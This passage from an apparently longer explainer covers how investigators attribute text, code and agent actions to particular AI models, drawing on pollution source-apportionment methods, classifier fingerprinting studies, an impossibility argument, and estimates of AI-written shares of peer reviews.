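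Suppose that A and B wrote all the emails over three weeks, with A's share falling from 75 to 50 to 25 per cent. "Regards" then falls from 50 to 40 to 30 per cent of the emails, "Thanks" rises from 20 to 30 to 40 per cent, and "Sincerely" stays at 30. An investigator who has only those figures, and knows that there were two models, could explain them in any of these ways:

| | The truth | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
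|---|---|---|---|
| First model: "Regards", "Thanks", "Sincerely" | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.70, 0, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 |
| Second model: "Regards", "Thanks", "Sincerely" | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0, 0.70, 0.30 |
| First model's share in weeks 1, 2 and 3 | 75%, 50%, 25% | 50%, 25%, 0% | 100%, 80%, 60% |
| First model's average share | 50% | 25% | 80% |

All three explanations reproduce the data exactly. The two alternatives are the extremes, so the first model's average share could be anything from 25 to 80 per cent. Chemists have the same problem when they separate the spectra of mixed substances. Sawall and Neymeyr's *How to compute the Area of Feasible Solutions* describes a way to map all the non-negative solutions, so that chemists can see how much additional knowledge of the reaction narrows the range. In the email example, testing A alone would narrow its average share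 to between 33 and 67 per cent. To determine the share, the police would have to test both models.

Ordinary error bars can miss this ambiguity. They often come from the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. The EPA's program offers the bootstrap, but Norris and colleagues explain that it captures random error and only part of the rotational ambiguity. A second procedure, displacement, tests how sensitive the solution is to small changes. It covers the ambiguity but not random error, so the program also offers a combination of the two.

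Jin and colleagues ran into the problem when analysing particles from the summit of Greenland's ice sheet. They fitted a standard least-squares factorization with and without a penalty that favours small values. The two sets of results differed by far more than their bootstrap errors, which were small because each version gave consistent results across resamples. The data didn't fully determine the results, so they depended partly on the choice of penalty.

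### Sources at the corners of a cone

The ambiguity can be resolved with data that include nearly unmixed records of each source. Each record can be treated as an arrow whose coordinates are its measurements. Because a record is a sum of source profiles with non-negative weights, its arrow must lie inside a cone whose edges point along the profiles. With three sources, dividing each record by its total turns the arrows into points on a flat slice of the cone, which is the triangle that Jin and colleagues used for the dust in Baltimore. Many triangles can enclose the points if they all stay near the middle, but only one fits if the points reach the corners.

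The classic condition, separability, requires at least one record for each source in which no other source is active. Outdoor measurements rarely meet it, because traffic continues while a smelter runs. Other conditions restrict the profiles, either by requiring a tracer for every source or by requiring at least $K-1$ pollutants to be absent from each source's emissions. AI models seldom avoid a common word completely, but a watermark is an attempt to create a tracer.

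Jin and colleagues' theorem replaces separability with a weaker condition. Each source must have some chance of coming arbitrarily close to being the only one active, but the others never have to stop completely. The theorem also assumes that the profiles are fixed, that at least one of the competing profile tables has full rank, and that the amounts from each source follow a stable long-run pattern that will be visible in a long enough record. Neighbouring records may depend on each other, and an extension allows regular cycles such as seasons.

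Under these conditions, any two factorizations of the data must agree on the source attribution matrix, except for the order in which they list the sources. Its entries are

$$\phi_{kj} = \frac{\mu_k H_{kj}}{\sum_{\ell} \mu_\ell H_{\ell j}}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average amount from source $k$. The entry $\phi_{kj}$ is the fraction of pollutant $j$ that came from source $k$. In the original example with A, B and C, the column for "Regards" would be 79, 16 and 5 per cent. Changing the scale of a source's profile has no effect on these fractions, because $\mu_k$ changes in the opposite direction.

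Some kinds of faulty measurement also leave the fractions unchanged. If victims report emails ending with "Regards" twice as often as others, A still wrote 79 per cent of the reported emails with that ending, provided the bias is constant and depends only on the ending. But A's share of all reported emails would rise from 50 to 58 per cent, so the attribution matrix doesn't correct the overall total for this bias. The theorem also doesn't name the sources, so investigators would still need other evidence to tell which one is A.

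Jin and colleagues also prove that the estimate from the Baltimore study's corner-picking procedure approaches the true matrix as records accumulate. It did so in simulations, except when they added a moderate amount of a more complicated measurement error that the theorem doesn't cover. In that case, some error remained in the estimate no matter how many records they used.

It is hard to check whether sources really come close to dominating. In the Greenland data, which covered 2,025 days and ten elements, the researchers found six sources. Each made up more than 80 per cent of the normalized total on roughly 2 to 16 days (0.1 to 0.8 per cent of them). Even when the researchers left out the days that the program had chosen as corners, each source still reached at least 89 per cent on some other day. This is encouraging but partly circular, because the percentages depend on where the program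 put the corners. In the three-week email example, the same procedure would choose weeks 1 and 3 as the corners, as if one model had produced all the emails in week 1 and the other all those in week 3. It would attribute 62.5 per cent of the "Regards" emails to A, when the true figure is 75.

AI evidence would meet the condition if each model wrote nearly everything in at least one batch, such as the text from one week or one criminal's account. The stable pattern may be harder to find, because providers update models, which changes their profiles, and withdraw them, which permanently changes how much each one contributes.

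### Reporting only the sources that can be separated

Bhardwaj and Subramanian's method estimates how much several known types of source contribute to pollution at a few sensors in a city. It first calculates the pattern that each source would produce across the sensors and hours, given the wind, and removes whatever could equally be background pollution. It then tests whether the remaining patterns can be told apart, and includes the answer in the result. The researchers set the thresholds in advance so that nobody can adjust them later to keep an answer they like.

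One test is for full rank, and another uses the smallest singular value of the table of patterns, written $\sigma_J$. This number measures how little the data can change when the amounts change by one unit in the least visible direction. If $E$ is the noise, the error in the estimated amounts is at most

$$\frac{2\lVert E\rVert}{\sigma_J}$$

so a small $\sigma_J$ permits a large error even when there is little noise. A third test flags sources that are too faint to detect. A fourth compares patterns in pairs by their coherence, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common.

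When the coherence of two sources is too close to 1, the method links them and recommends reporting only their combined contribution. But if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group even when A and C are easy to separate, so the method also lists the pairs that caused the merger.

In the email example, the coherence is 0.62 between A and B and 0.999 between A and its fine-tune. An investigator following this advice would name A and B separately but report A and its fine-tune as one family. The writing app's coherence is 0.91 with A and 0.89 with B, so a strict threshold might link it to neither, even though the shares have no unique solution. In such cases, the method gives a general warning that the sources are unresolved instead of inventing a group.

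Bhardwaj and Subramanian tested the method on simulated pollution. In some runs the wind made two sources look the same at the sensors, and in others the background looked like a source. Their method raised a warning every time. Simple versions of CMB, PMF and non-negative least squares never did, and reported a confident split between sources that nobody could have separated from those data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CMB, because the EPA's own CMB program lists groups of sources that it can't separate, along with the total for each group.

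When the method was applied to real measurements from New Delhi, brick kilns, industry, traffic and activity linked to population density were all separable in each of four weeks in May 2018. Population-related activity had the largest estimated contribution in the first three weeks, and brick kilns had the largest in the fourth. The change fits the push to finish firing bricks before the monsoon, but nobody knows the true contributions. The method also assumes that its list of sources and its model of the wind are correct. If an unlisted source produces a pattern that the listed ones could also produce, the method attributes its pollution to them, and the fit does not reveal the error.

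## Recognising a model by its ordinary output

The police in the email example knew how often A, B and C used each ending because they had tested all three models. Real models also have such habits. In figures that Scientific American published, ChatGPT used "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", while Gemini did the opposite. These regularities form a model's output fingerprint, the AI counterpart of a source profile. They distinguish its ordinary output from that of other models, although nobody put them there deliberately.

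*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from the model's own characteristics, from watermarks, which someone embeds on purpose. Investigators can therefore look for a fingerprint in any text, even if the provider took no steps to make its output traceable. But the conclusion is usually only a probability, as Liu and colleagues note.

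### How a classifier learns a fingerprint

A model's fingerprint can involve thousands of words and phrases, so researchers usually have a program called a classifier learn it from examples. A classifier assigns each item to one of a fixed set of categories, in this case the candidate models. Researchers send the same prompts to every candidate and label each answer with the model that wrote it. They train the classifier on most of the answers and test it on the rest. Using the same prompts matters because if model A wrote only invoices and model B wrote only reminders, the classifier might just learn to recognise invoices.

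A simple classifier counts features, such as how often each word occurs, and gives every candidate a score:

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_f w_{kf}\,x_f, \qquad P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

- $x_f$ is how often feature $f$ occurs in the text.
- $w_{kf}$ is a weight, which is high if the feature points towards model $k$ and low if it points away.
- $b_k$ is a starting score for model $k$.
- $P(k)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to model $k$. The probabilities for all the candidates add up to one.

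Training adjusts the weights and starting scores until the model that wrote each training text gets a high probability. If endings were the only features, an email ending with "Regards" would get 67 per cent for A, 22 for B and 11 for C. Because the training data contain equally many emails from each model, these figures assume equal shares, as the simplest food-poisoning method does. They need correcting before anyone adds them up to estimate each model's share.

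Stronger classifiers are neural networks that have already learned to represent text as lists of numbers. They can use word order and meaning as well as word counts, but it's harder to find out what they rely on.

Another possible feature is how far a text can be compressed. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, compressed texts with gzip, which shrinks files by storing repeated strings only once. They divided the compressed size by the original size, so a lower ratio means a more repetitive text. In documents of about 480 words, text from six GPT and Llama models had lower ratios on average than text by people. Related measures also differed between the two model families. The gap between people and models shrank in social media posts, which are shorter and more fragmented. Compressibility is a single number, so by itself it is unlikely to separate many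 models.

### Telling chatbots apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. People find this much harder. The researchers themselves were right only 60 to 70 per cent of the time, even when choosing between just two models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

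The test answers were new to the classifier, but the prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with four open-weight models, where guessing would give 25 per cent. A classifier trained on one collection of mostly artificial conversations scored 96 per cent on that collection, and 90 and 92 per cent on two collections of real users' conversations with chatbots. Across every pairing of four prompt collections, accuracy on an unfamiliar collection was between 88 and 99 per cent. This helps investigators, who will rarely know what prompt a criminal used.

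To find out what makes up the fingerprint, the researchers altered the five chatbots' answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier was given | Accuracy among five chatbots |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
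| Formatting only (headings, lists, bold type), with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Answers that another model had paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Answers that another model had translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers that another model had summarised | 58.1% |

Much of a model's fingerprint is how often it uses each word, which is the kind of profile that the mixing equation requires. ChatGPT often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Word order matters little. A simple classifier that counted only words and pairs of words was still 85.5 per cent accurate.

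The results for paraphrase and translation show that some of the fingerprint survives rewriting, probably because models differ in content and level of detail as well as wording. But GPT-4o mini had rewritten the test answers and the classifiers' thousands of training answers in the same way. An investigator usually doesn't know whether a criminal rewrote a text, let alone how, and a classifier trained only on unaltered answers may do much worse on rewritten ones.

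Changing a model's temperature doesn't seem to do much to hide which model wrote a text, because the setting leaves only slight traces. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five temperature settings had produced a text, and it was right only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

The classifier was less accurate with closely related models. Among four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, it was right 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It also had no way to answer "none of these". When the researchers trained a classifier on five models and then gave it answers from Grok, which wasn't among them, it attributed 82.8 per cent of the answers to ChatGPT. A high score on a fixed list of candidates is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform when the true source is missing from the list.

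### Where the fingerprint comes from

If fingerprints came only from training data, models from two companies that trained on the same data would have the same fingerprint. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) tested this in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*. They began with six public models of similar size from different developers and had each continue web pages from their first 50 characters. A neural classifier trained on a million texts per model identified the source model with 85.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. Some clues pointed directly to the training data. Sarashina2, a Japanese company's model, often wrote "XXXX", a common way of masking telephone numbers and email addresses.

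The researchers then trained their own models on identical data and had a classifier choose among three at a time, so guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time.

| What differed among the three models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Size | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the weights) | 49.4% |
| Random starting weights and order of the training data | 46.1% |
| Random starting weights only | 39.9% |

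In all these tests, Suzuki and colleagues randomly split the texts into training and test sets, so the test texts had the same kind of openings as the training texts. The figures might be lower for other kinds of writing.

Differences in training data seem to account for most of the fingerprint, but random variation in training also contributes a little. The same is true of fine-tuned models. When the researchers fine-tuned one model three times on the same data in different orders, the classifier identified which of the three had produced a text 40.3 per cent of the time. This is almost useless for attributing a single email, since the classifier would be wrong more often than right, but it might help with thousands of emails that investigators know came from one model.

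### Attributing code

Code should be harder to attribute than prose because programming languages have strict rules and many tasks have only a few sensible solutions. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) suggests that models also write similar code because they are trained on overlapping code and have similar designs.

Even so, classifiers do well. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen solve 2,869 programming puzzles in C, Go, Java and Python, once with explanatory comments and once without. They trained a classifier to identify which model wrote the code and tested it on 228 puzzles kept out of the training data, though the instructions to the models had the same form throughout. Its accuracy averaged 92.7 per cent on code without comments and 98.4 per cent on code with them, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four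 models.

Claude chose longer variable names, and Qwen wrote the shortest programs. In Java, programmers usually mark a new word inside a name with a capital letter, but DeepSeek and Qwen used underscores more often than the other two models did. Programs for easy puzzles were often harder to attribute than programs for difficult ones, perhaps because an easy puzzle tends to have one standard solution.

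Guo and colleagues also tested the classifier on a language it had never seen. After training on C, Go and Java without comments, it attributed only 69.7 per cent of Python programs correctly. With comments, it attributed 93.5 per cent correctly, because a model's style of explanation changes less between programming languages than its code does. However, anyone can easily delete comments, so the results without them are the better guide to malicious code. Even those results may overstate its accuracy on real software, where people and several models may have edited the same file.

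*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports 95.4 per cent accuracy in identifying which of five models wrote a C program, and 97.6 per cent in distinguishing GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o. Two models from one provider can evidently write code quite differently. According to *GoCoMA* (2026), the benchmark behind these results contains solutions from eight models to each of 4,000 tasks. The scores would therefore be less impressive if solutions to the same task appeared in both the training and test data.

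### Attributing an agent's actions

Sometimes an agent leaves a record of its actions but no text. Those actions depend on both the model and the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its decisions.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models browse Wikipedia to answer questions and Amazon to shop. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing. From each session the researchers calculated 41 features, such as the average pause between clicks and how widely the clicks were spread across the screen. They used the F1 score to measure how well a classifier could identify the model from these features. The score combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. A perfect score is 100 per cent, and guessing would give about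 7 per cent.

When the test used new questions of the same type on the same website, the average F1 ranged from 73 to 79 per cent across the four sets of tasks. Scores were much lower with more candidates, falling from 97 per cent with two to 78 per cent with all 14 on one set of Wikipedia questions. Longer records improved the average, from 27 per cent after ten recorded events to 72 per cent after a hundred.

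These fingerprints transferred much less well than those in Sun and colleagues' chatbot answers. A classifier trained on one set of tasks scored only 41 to 56 per cent on another set on the same website. Qwen3.5-27B's F1 score on Wikipedia fell from above 90 per cent to below 2. When the researchers changed the harness, average performance fell almost to chance. Training on sessions from both harnesses brought it back to between 74 and 81 per cent. The fingerprint in this study is a profile of a model in a particular harness doing a particular kind of task. It may also depend on the hardware, because pauses were the strongest clue and the researchers didn't vary the type or location of the machines that ran the models.

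A change of task reduces identification accuracy less in some settings. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that accuracy for coding agents changed by less than one percentage point when the test tasks were absent from the training data.

In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) got better results with coding agents by choosing the tasks themselves. They gave 24 models the same six tasks, which included a tool that failed temporarily and a test that contradicted the instructions. With a separate set of reference runs for each of three harnesses, they identified the model 91 to 99 per cent of the time. When they added models other than these 24, balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, was about 80 per cent. The test tasks were deliberately the same as the reference tasks, so this method can check a service that is still running but can't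 attribute a log from a past incident.

The harness can have its own fingerprint. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, in three open-source agents to fingerprint the agents rather than the model. A website owner who recognises a visitor's behaviour may therefore have recognised the agent without learning which model it used.

### An argument that outputs cannot identify a model

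In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models might be responsible and could test each one. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, argue that attribution is impossible in most other circumstances, even with unlimited data. They rely on a theory of language learning that Gold published in 1967. Applied to AI models, it has these premises:

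1. Each model corresponds to a "language", the set of all texts that it can produce. In a probabilistic version, each text in the set also has a probability.
2. The investigator sees an endless sequence of texts from one model. Every text that the model can produce appears at least once, but the texts may come in any order, including one that an adversary has chosen to mislead.
3. After each text, the investigator names a candidate that could have produced everything seen so far.
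4. The investigator succeeds only if the guesses eventually settle on the right model, whichever model it is and whatever the order.

Whether success is possible then depends on the number of candidates and on whether their texts have probabilities.

| | Candidates differ in which texts they can produce | Candidates also have probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many candidates | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
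| A finite list | Possible | Sometimes impossible, even with two |

Texts that contain only the letter x illustrate the impossibility for infinitely many candidates. Suppose one candidate can write only "x", another can write "x" and "xx", a third can go up to "xxx", and so on, while one more candidate can write any number of x's. If the longest text so far has 50 letters, the source could be the candidate that stops at 50 or the one that never stops. An investigator who names the limited candidate will be wrong if a longer text arrives, and will then face the same choice again, while one who names the unlimited candidate may never find out that the source had a limit. Cebrian and colleagues compare the unlimited candidate to a base model, and the limited ones to fine-tunes that produce only a fixed set of texts.

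Adding probabilities to an infinite list doesn't help, because the order of the texts doesn't have to reflect them.

Output can be attributed to one of a finite list of models even if we know only which texts each model can write, and not how likely it is to write them. Suppose model E can write everything that model D can, plus some texts that D can't. If E is the source, one of those extra texts will eventually appear and rule out D. This method is hard to apply to modern models because they can write almost anything when asked, so few texts are truly impossible for any of them.

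The paper's new result concerns a finite list with probabilities. Cebrian and colleagues construct two sources that can produce exactly the same texts but at different rates. An adversary could present every text once, from shortest to longest. This sequence would be the same for both sources, so no method could use it to tell them apart.

### When frequencies do carry information

This last result depends entirely on the assumption that the texts may arrive in any order. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that differences in frequency might show over time if the texts were a random sample of the model's output. For their own two sources, those differences would show very quickly.

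Both sources write strings of x's. If $n$ is the number of x's, the probabilities are as follows:

| | Odd $n$ | Even $n$ | All odd lengths together | All even lengths together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source P | $\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 2^{-n}$ | $\tfrac{3}{2}\cdot 2^{-n}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Source Q | $\tfrac{5}{4}\cdot 2^{-n}$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^{-n}$ | 5/6 | 1/6 |

Only whether the length is odd or even helps to separate the two. An odd string is 0.6 times as likely under P as under Q, and an even string is 3 times as likely. Suppose the odds start out equal and P is the true source. Half the strings will be even on average, so the logarithm of the odds in favour of P grows by an average of

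$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 \approx 0.29$$

per string. The unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, which takes $4.6/0.29 \approx 16$ strings. For example, eight odd and eight even strings give odds of $0.6^8 \times 3^8 \approx 110$ to 1. If Q is the true source, the average is 0.24 nats and it takes about 19 strings.

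After 16 random strings from P, the evidence will wrongly favour Q about one time in ten, but after 100 strings it will do so about one time in 10,000. A modest random sample and known probabilities therefore make it easy to separate two sources that nobody can separate under Gold's rules.

What the criminal did determines which premise is closer to a real incident. A criminal who sends out whatever the model returns provides something like a random sample of its answers to those prompts, but one who picks among the answers can distort the frequencies. A criminal using P could imitate Q perfectly by discarding four out of every five even strings, only 40 per cent of the total output. But this works because each string has just one revealing feature. A long email has hundreds, and a model may have to produce a huge number of emails before one happens to match another model's typical output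 on all of them, so it would be much easier to rewrite the email.

The premise about order is thus too pessimistic for ordinary incidents, although it's a fair warning about evidence that someone has selected.

### Single items and unlimited fine-tunes

Part of the argument holds for a single text. If two models can both write a text, the text can't prove which one did. It can only change the odds, and one string from P or Q changes them by a factor of at most three.

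A single long text can still be strong evidence. Sun and colleagues found that their classifiers were right about half the time when given only the first token of a chatbot's answer. Accuracy rose with more text and began to level off at about 256 tokens, which is less than a page. A full letter is therefore much stronger evidence than a two-line message.

The argument about infinitely many candidates is weaker as it stands, because it needs fine-tunes that can produce only a fixed set of texts. A real fine-tune usually changes how likely each text is but can still write almost anything. Random sampling still leaves a similar problem, though. However many emails the police collect, someone could make a fine-tune whose habits differ too little from the original's for those emails to reveal the difference.

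In the running example, the police need many more emails to tell A from another model when the two are similar. Suppose they know that one model wrote a pile of emails, and they use only the endings. If A wrote the pile, they need about ten emails on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 for A over B. They need about 2,200 to reach the same odds for A over the fine-tune that uses the endings 58, 12 and 30 per cent of the time, and about 200,000 for a fine-tune ten times closer to A. In each case they must also know the other model's profile, which they can't measure if its maker never released the model.

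Investigators can therefore say which of the models they tested fits the output best, and sometimes by how much, but they can't rule out every fine-tune someone might have made.

### How many candidates are there?

Cebrian and colleagues try to count the possibilities. They used a Stanford University catalogue that listed 359 language models and 112 datasets in January 2025, and calculated

$$N = C + O\,(1 + D)$$

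where $C$ is the number of closed models, $O$ is the number of open-weight models and $D$ is the number of datasets. Each open-weight model counts once as it is and once more for every dataset that someone could use to fine-tune it. With 112 datasets, every open-weight model becomes 113 candidates.

The number of candidates grew from about ten in 2019 to more than 30,000 by 2025, doubling about every six months. If fine-tuners can combine two datasets, there are about a million candidates, and the number doubles in a little over four months. With three datasets, there are nearly ten million, and the number doubles in less than three and a half months.

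These figures count possible combinations of models and datasets, and nobody has shown that most of the resulting fine-tunes exist. The formula assumes that anyone could fine-tune any open-weight model on any listed dataset, and that every result is a separate candidate. Much of the rapid growth comes from multiplying the number of open-weight models by the number of datasets. If each number doubled every year, their product would double every six months. Many of the fine-tunes might also write so much like their parent model that an investigator would treat them as one family.

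Cebrian and colleagues also estimate that comparing a 100,000-token text with every known model would take minutes on the world's fastest supercomputer. That is a lot of computation, but possible for a single important case. Access is a more serious obstacle, because the comparison requires each model's token probabilities, and providers of closed models may not reveal them.

In other ways the count is too low. Two people who fine-tune the same model on the same dataset with different settings will get different models, but the formula counts them as one. It also includes only datasets in the catalogue, so it would miss a model that a criminal fine-tuned on a stolen mailbox.

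## Estimating each model's share of a mixed collection

An investigator who can't tell which model wrote a particular email may still be able to estimate how many emails each model wrote. If the investigator knows how often each kind of mistake about single emails happens, they can correct the totals.

### Why counting labels gives the wrong shares

Running a classifier on every item and counting its labels can give the wrong shares. Suppose the police use a classifier that assigns each email to the model that uses its ending most often: "Regards" to A, "Thanks" to B and "Sincerely" to C. It labels 59 per cent of the emails correctly. Counting the labels gives A 38 per cent of the collection, B 24 and C 38, when the true shares are 50, 30 and 20. C's count is almost double its true share because A and B wrote most of the "Sincerely" emails.

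Collecting more emails doesn't help, because the counts converge on the wrong figures. But the mixing equation used those same figures, 38, 24 and 38, and gave the right answer. A classifier's label is another measurable feature of a text, so the rate at which a model's texts receive each label can serve as that model's source profile.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

With two models the correction takes one line. Suppose a classifier labels 90 per cent of A's items as A, but also 20 per cent of B's. If $a$ is A's true share, $t$ is the first rate and $f$ is the second, the fraction of the collection labelled A is

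$$L = ta + f(1-a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{L-f}{t-f}$$

If the classifier labels 41 per cent of the collection as A, then $a = (0.41 - 0.20)/(0.90 - 0.20) = 0.30$. A wrote 30 per cent, not 41. In a collection of 1,000 items, the average result would look like this:

| | Labelled A | Labelled B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrote | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| B wrote | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

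About a third of the A labels are wrong, so a single label is poor evidence that A produced an item. The corrected estimate of A's share is much more reliable, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points for 1,000 independent items, though this would rise to about 10 points for 50 items.

The size and direction of the bias depend on the true share. This classifier overstates A's share when the true share is below two-thirds and understates it when the true share is above two-thirds. If A had written 90 per cent of the collection, the classifier would attribute 83 per cent to A.

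The correction works only if $t$ and $f$ hold for the collection in question. If the classifier actually mislabels 25 per cent of B's items in this collection, A's true share is 25 per cent, but the police will still report 30 per cent. Error rates can vary widely between kinds of text. In the dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) reports that seven popular detectors wrongly classified more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but hardly any essays by American schoolchildren. A false positive rate measured on the schoolchildren's essays would be useless for correcting a count of the non-native speakers' essays.

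### Estimating the share without labels

Another approach never labels anything. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used it to estimate how much of the text in peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge each other's papers, came from AI. They had two sources, human reviewers and ChatGPT, and proceeded in four steps:

1. **Collect reference texts.** The human texts were reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, from 2018 to 2022. For the AI texts, the researchers gave GPT-4 papers and asked it to review them.
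2. **Measure the word distributions.** For every adjective $w$, they calculated $p(w)$, the fraction of human sentences that contain it, and $q(w)$, the same fraction for AI sentences.
3. **Test the method** on artificial collections with a known share of AI text.
4. **Estimate the share** in the real collection.

The distributions give each sentence $x$ a probability under each source. For human writing it is

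$$P(x) = \prod_{w \in x} p(w) \times \prod_{w \notin x} \bigl(1 - p(w)\bigr)$$

where the second product covers all the adjectives that the sentence doesn't contain. $Q(x)$ is the same with $q$ in place of $p$. This treats adjectives as if they occurred independently of each other, which is a simplification. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the sentences came from AI, the whole collection follows the mixture $(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$. The method picks the $\alpha$ that makes the observed sentences most probable, by maximizing

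$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl((1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\bigr)$$

Unless the best value is 0 or 1, it satisfies

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\alpha Q(x_i)}{(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)}$$

Each term in the sum is the probability that AI wrote sentence $i$, given the overall share. An ambiguous sentence therefore counts partly towards each source. The estimate is the share that equals the average of the probabilities calculated from it.

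One way to estimate the shares is to guess them, calculate the probability that each item came from each model, use the average probabilities as the next guess, and repeat. In the email example, starting from equal shares gives 37 per cent for A, 32 for B and 31 for C, the same wrong answer as the simplest food-poisoning method. A second round gives 40, 31 and 29, and further rounds approach the true shares of 50, 30 and 20.

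Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. If they know $P$ and $Q$ exactly and the texts are independent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|\hat\alpha - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{\kappa\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the estimate and $\kappa$ measures how much the two probabilities differ for the least informative text. The limit is very cautious. A and B use "Sincerely" equally often, which makes $\kappa$ zero and the limit infinite, even though the other two endings separate the models well.

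### How well it did when the answer was known

To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human reviews from before ChatGPT with AI reviews in known proportions. For comparison, they used the same reference texts to train a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, and counted the labels it assigned. The last column below shows those counts after the correction for misclassification, with error rates inferred from the results for the collections that contained 0 and 25 per cent AI text.

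| True share of AI text (ICLR 2023) | Maximum likelihood | Classifier's labels | Labels after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 8.0% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 14.7% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 19.0% | 15.3% | 20.1% |

Judged by its raw counts, the classifier looks much worse than it was, because most of its error was a bias that simple arithmetic removes. The correction worked less well on reviews from a different conference. In a set of NeurIPS reviews with 25 per cent AI text, the classifier labelled only 13.8 per cent as AI. Correcting for the ICLR error rates raises the estimate to 18 per cent, while maximum likelihood gave 24.1 per cent.

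Three ready-made detectors did far worse. One labelled over 99 per cent of the sentences as AI regardless of the true share, and another labelled almost none. The share labelled as AI by the third rose only from 11.3 to 12.1 per cent as the true share rose from 0 to 25 per cent. Correcting its labels would mean dividing by about 0.03, which would magnify any error in the count about thirty times.

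Maximum likelihood was also biased. It estimated an AI share of 1.6 per cent in ICLR reviews that contained no AI text, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.1 percentage points. The interval accounted for sampling error but not for the mismatch between the reference texts and the new ones, which caused nearly all of the error.

Estimates can be less accurate when the AI word distribution comes from a different model than the text. Using a distribution from GPT-3.5, Liang and colleagues estimated 12.1 per cent AI text in a collection with 10 per cent GPT-3.5 text, but 14.7 per cent in one with 10 per cent GPT-4 text. The method does detect the newer model, which they treat as a sign that it generalises, but an incident investigator who profiled last year's version of a model could overstate the model's share by almost half.

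### From 6.5 per cent to 21 per cent

Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 6.5 per cent of review sentences at CoRL 2023, 9.1 per cent at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6 per cent at ICLR 2024 and 16.9 per cent at EMNLP 2023, the first conferences to review papers after ChatGPT's release. Reviews for *Nature* journals showed no clear increase. Using ChatGPT only to fix spelling and grammar barely changed the estimates, but using it to expand a reviewer's notes into full sentences raised them. A high share therefore doesn't mean that AI supplied the opinions.

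The margins of error understate the uncertainty in these figures. The margin for EMNLP was half a point, but using adverbs instead of adjectives lowered the estimate to 11.7 per cent, and using nouns raised it to 25.5 per cent. Adjectives had done better than either in the tests, which is a good reason to prefer them, but the choice of features still affected the estimate far more than sampling error.

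Researchers have since applied the method widely. Liang's dissertation applies it to consumer complaints, job advertisements, and press releases from companies and the United Nations, with errors below 3.3 points in tests on company press releases. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to scientific papers and cites earlier tests with errors below 3.5 points.

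The best-known later figure for peer reviews comes instead from a classifier made by Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software. Pangram screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi (2025) reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that the software labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

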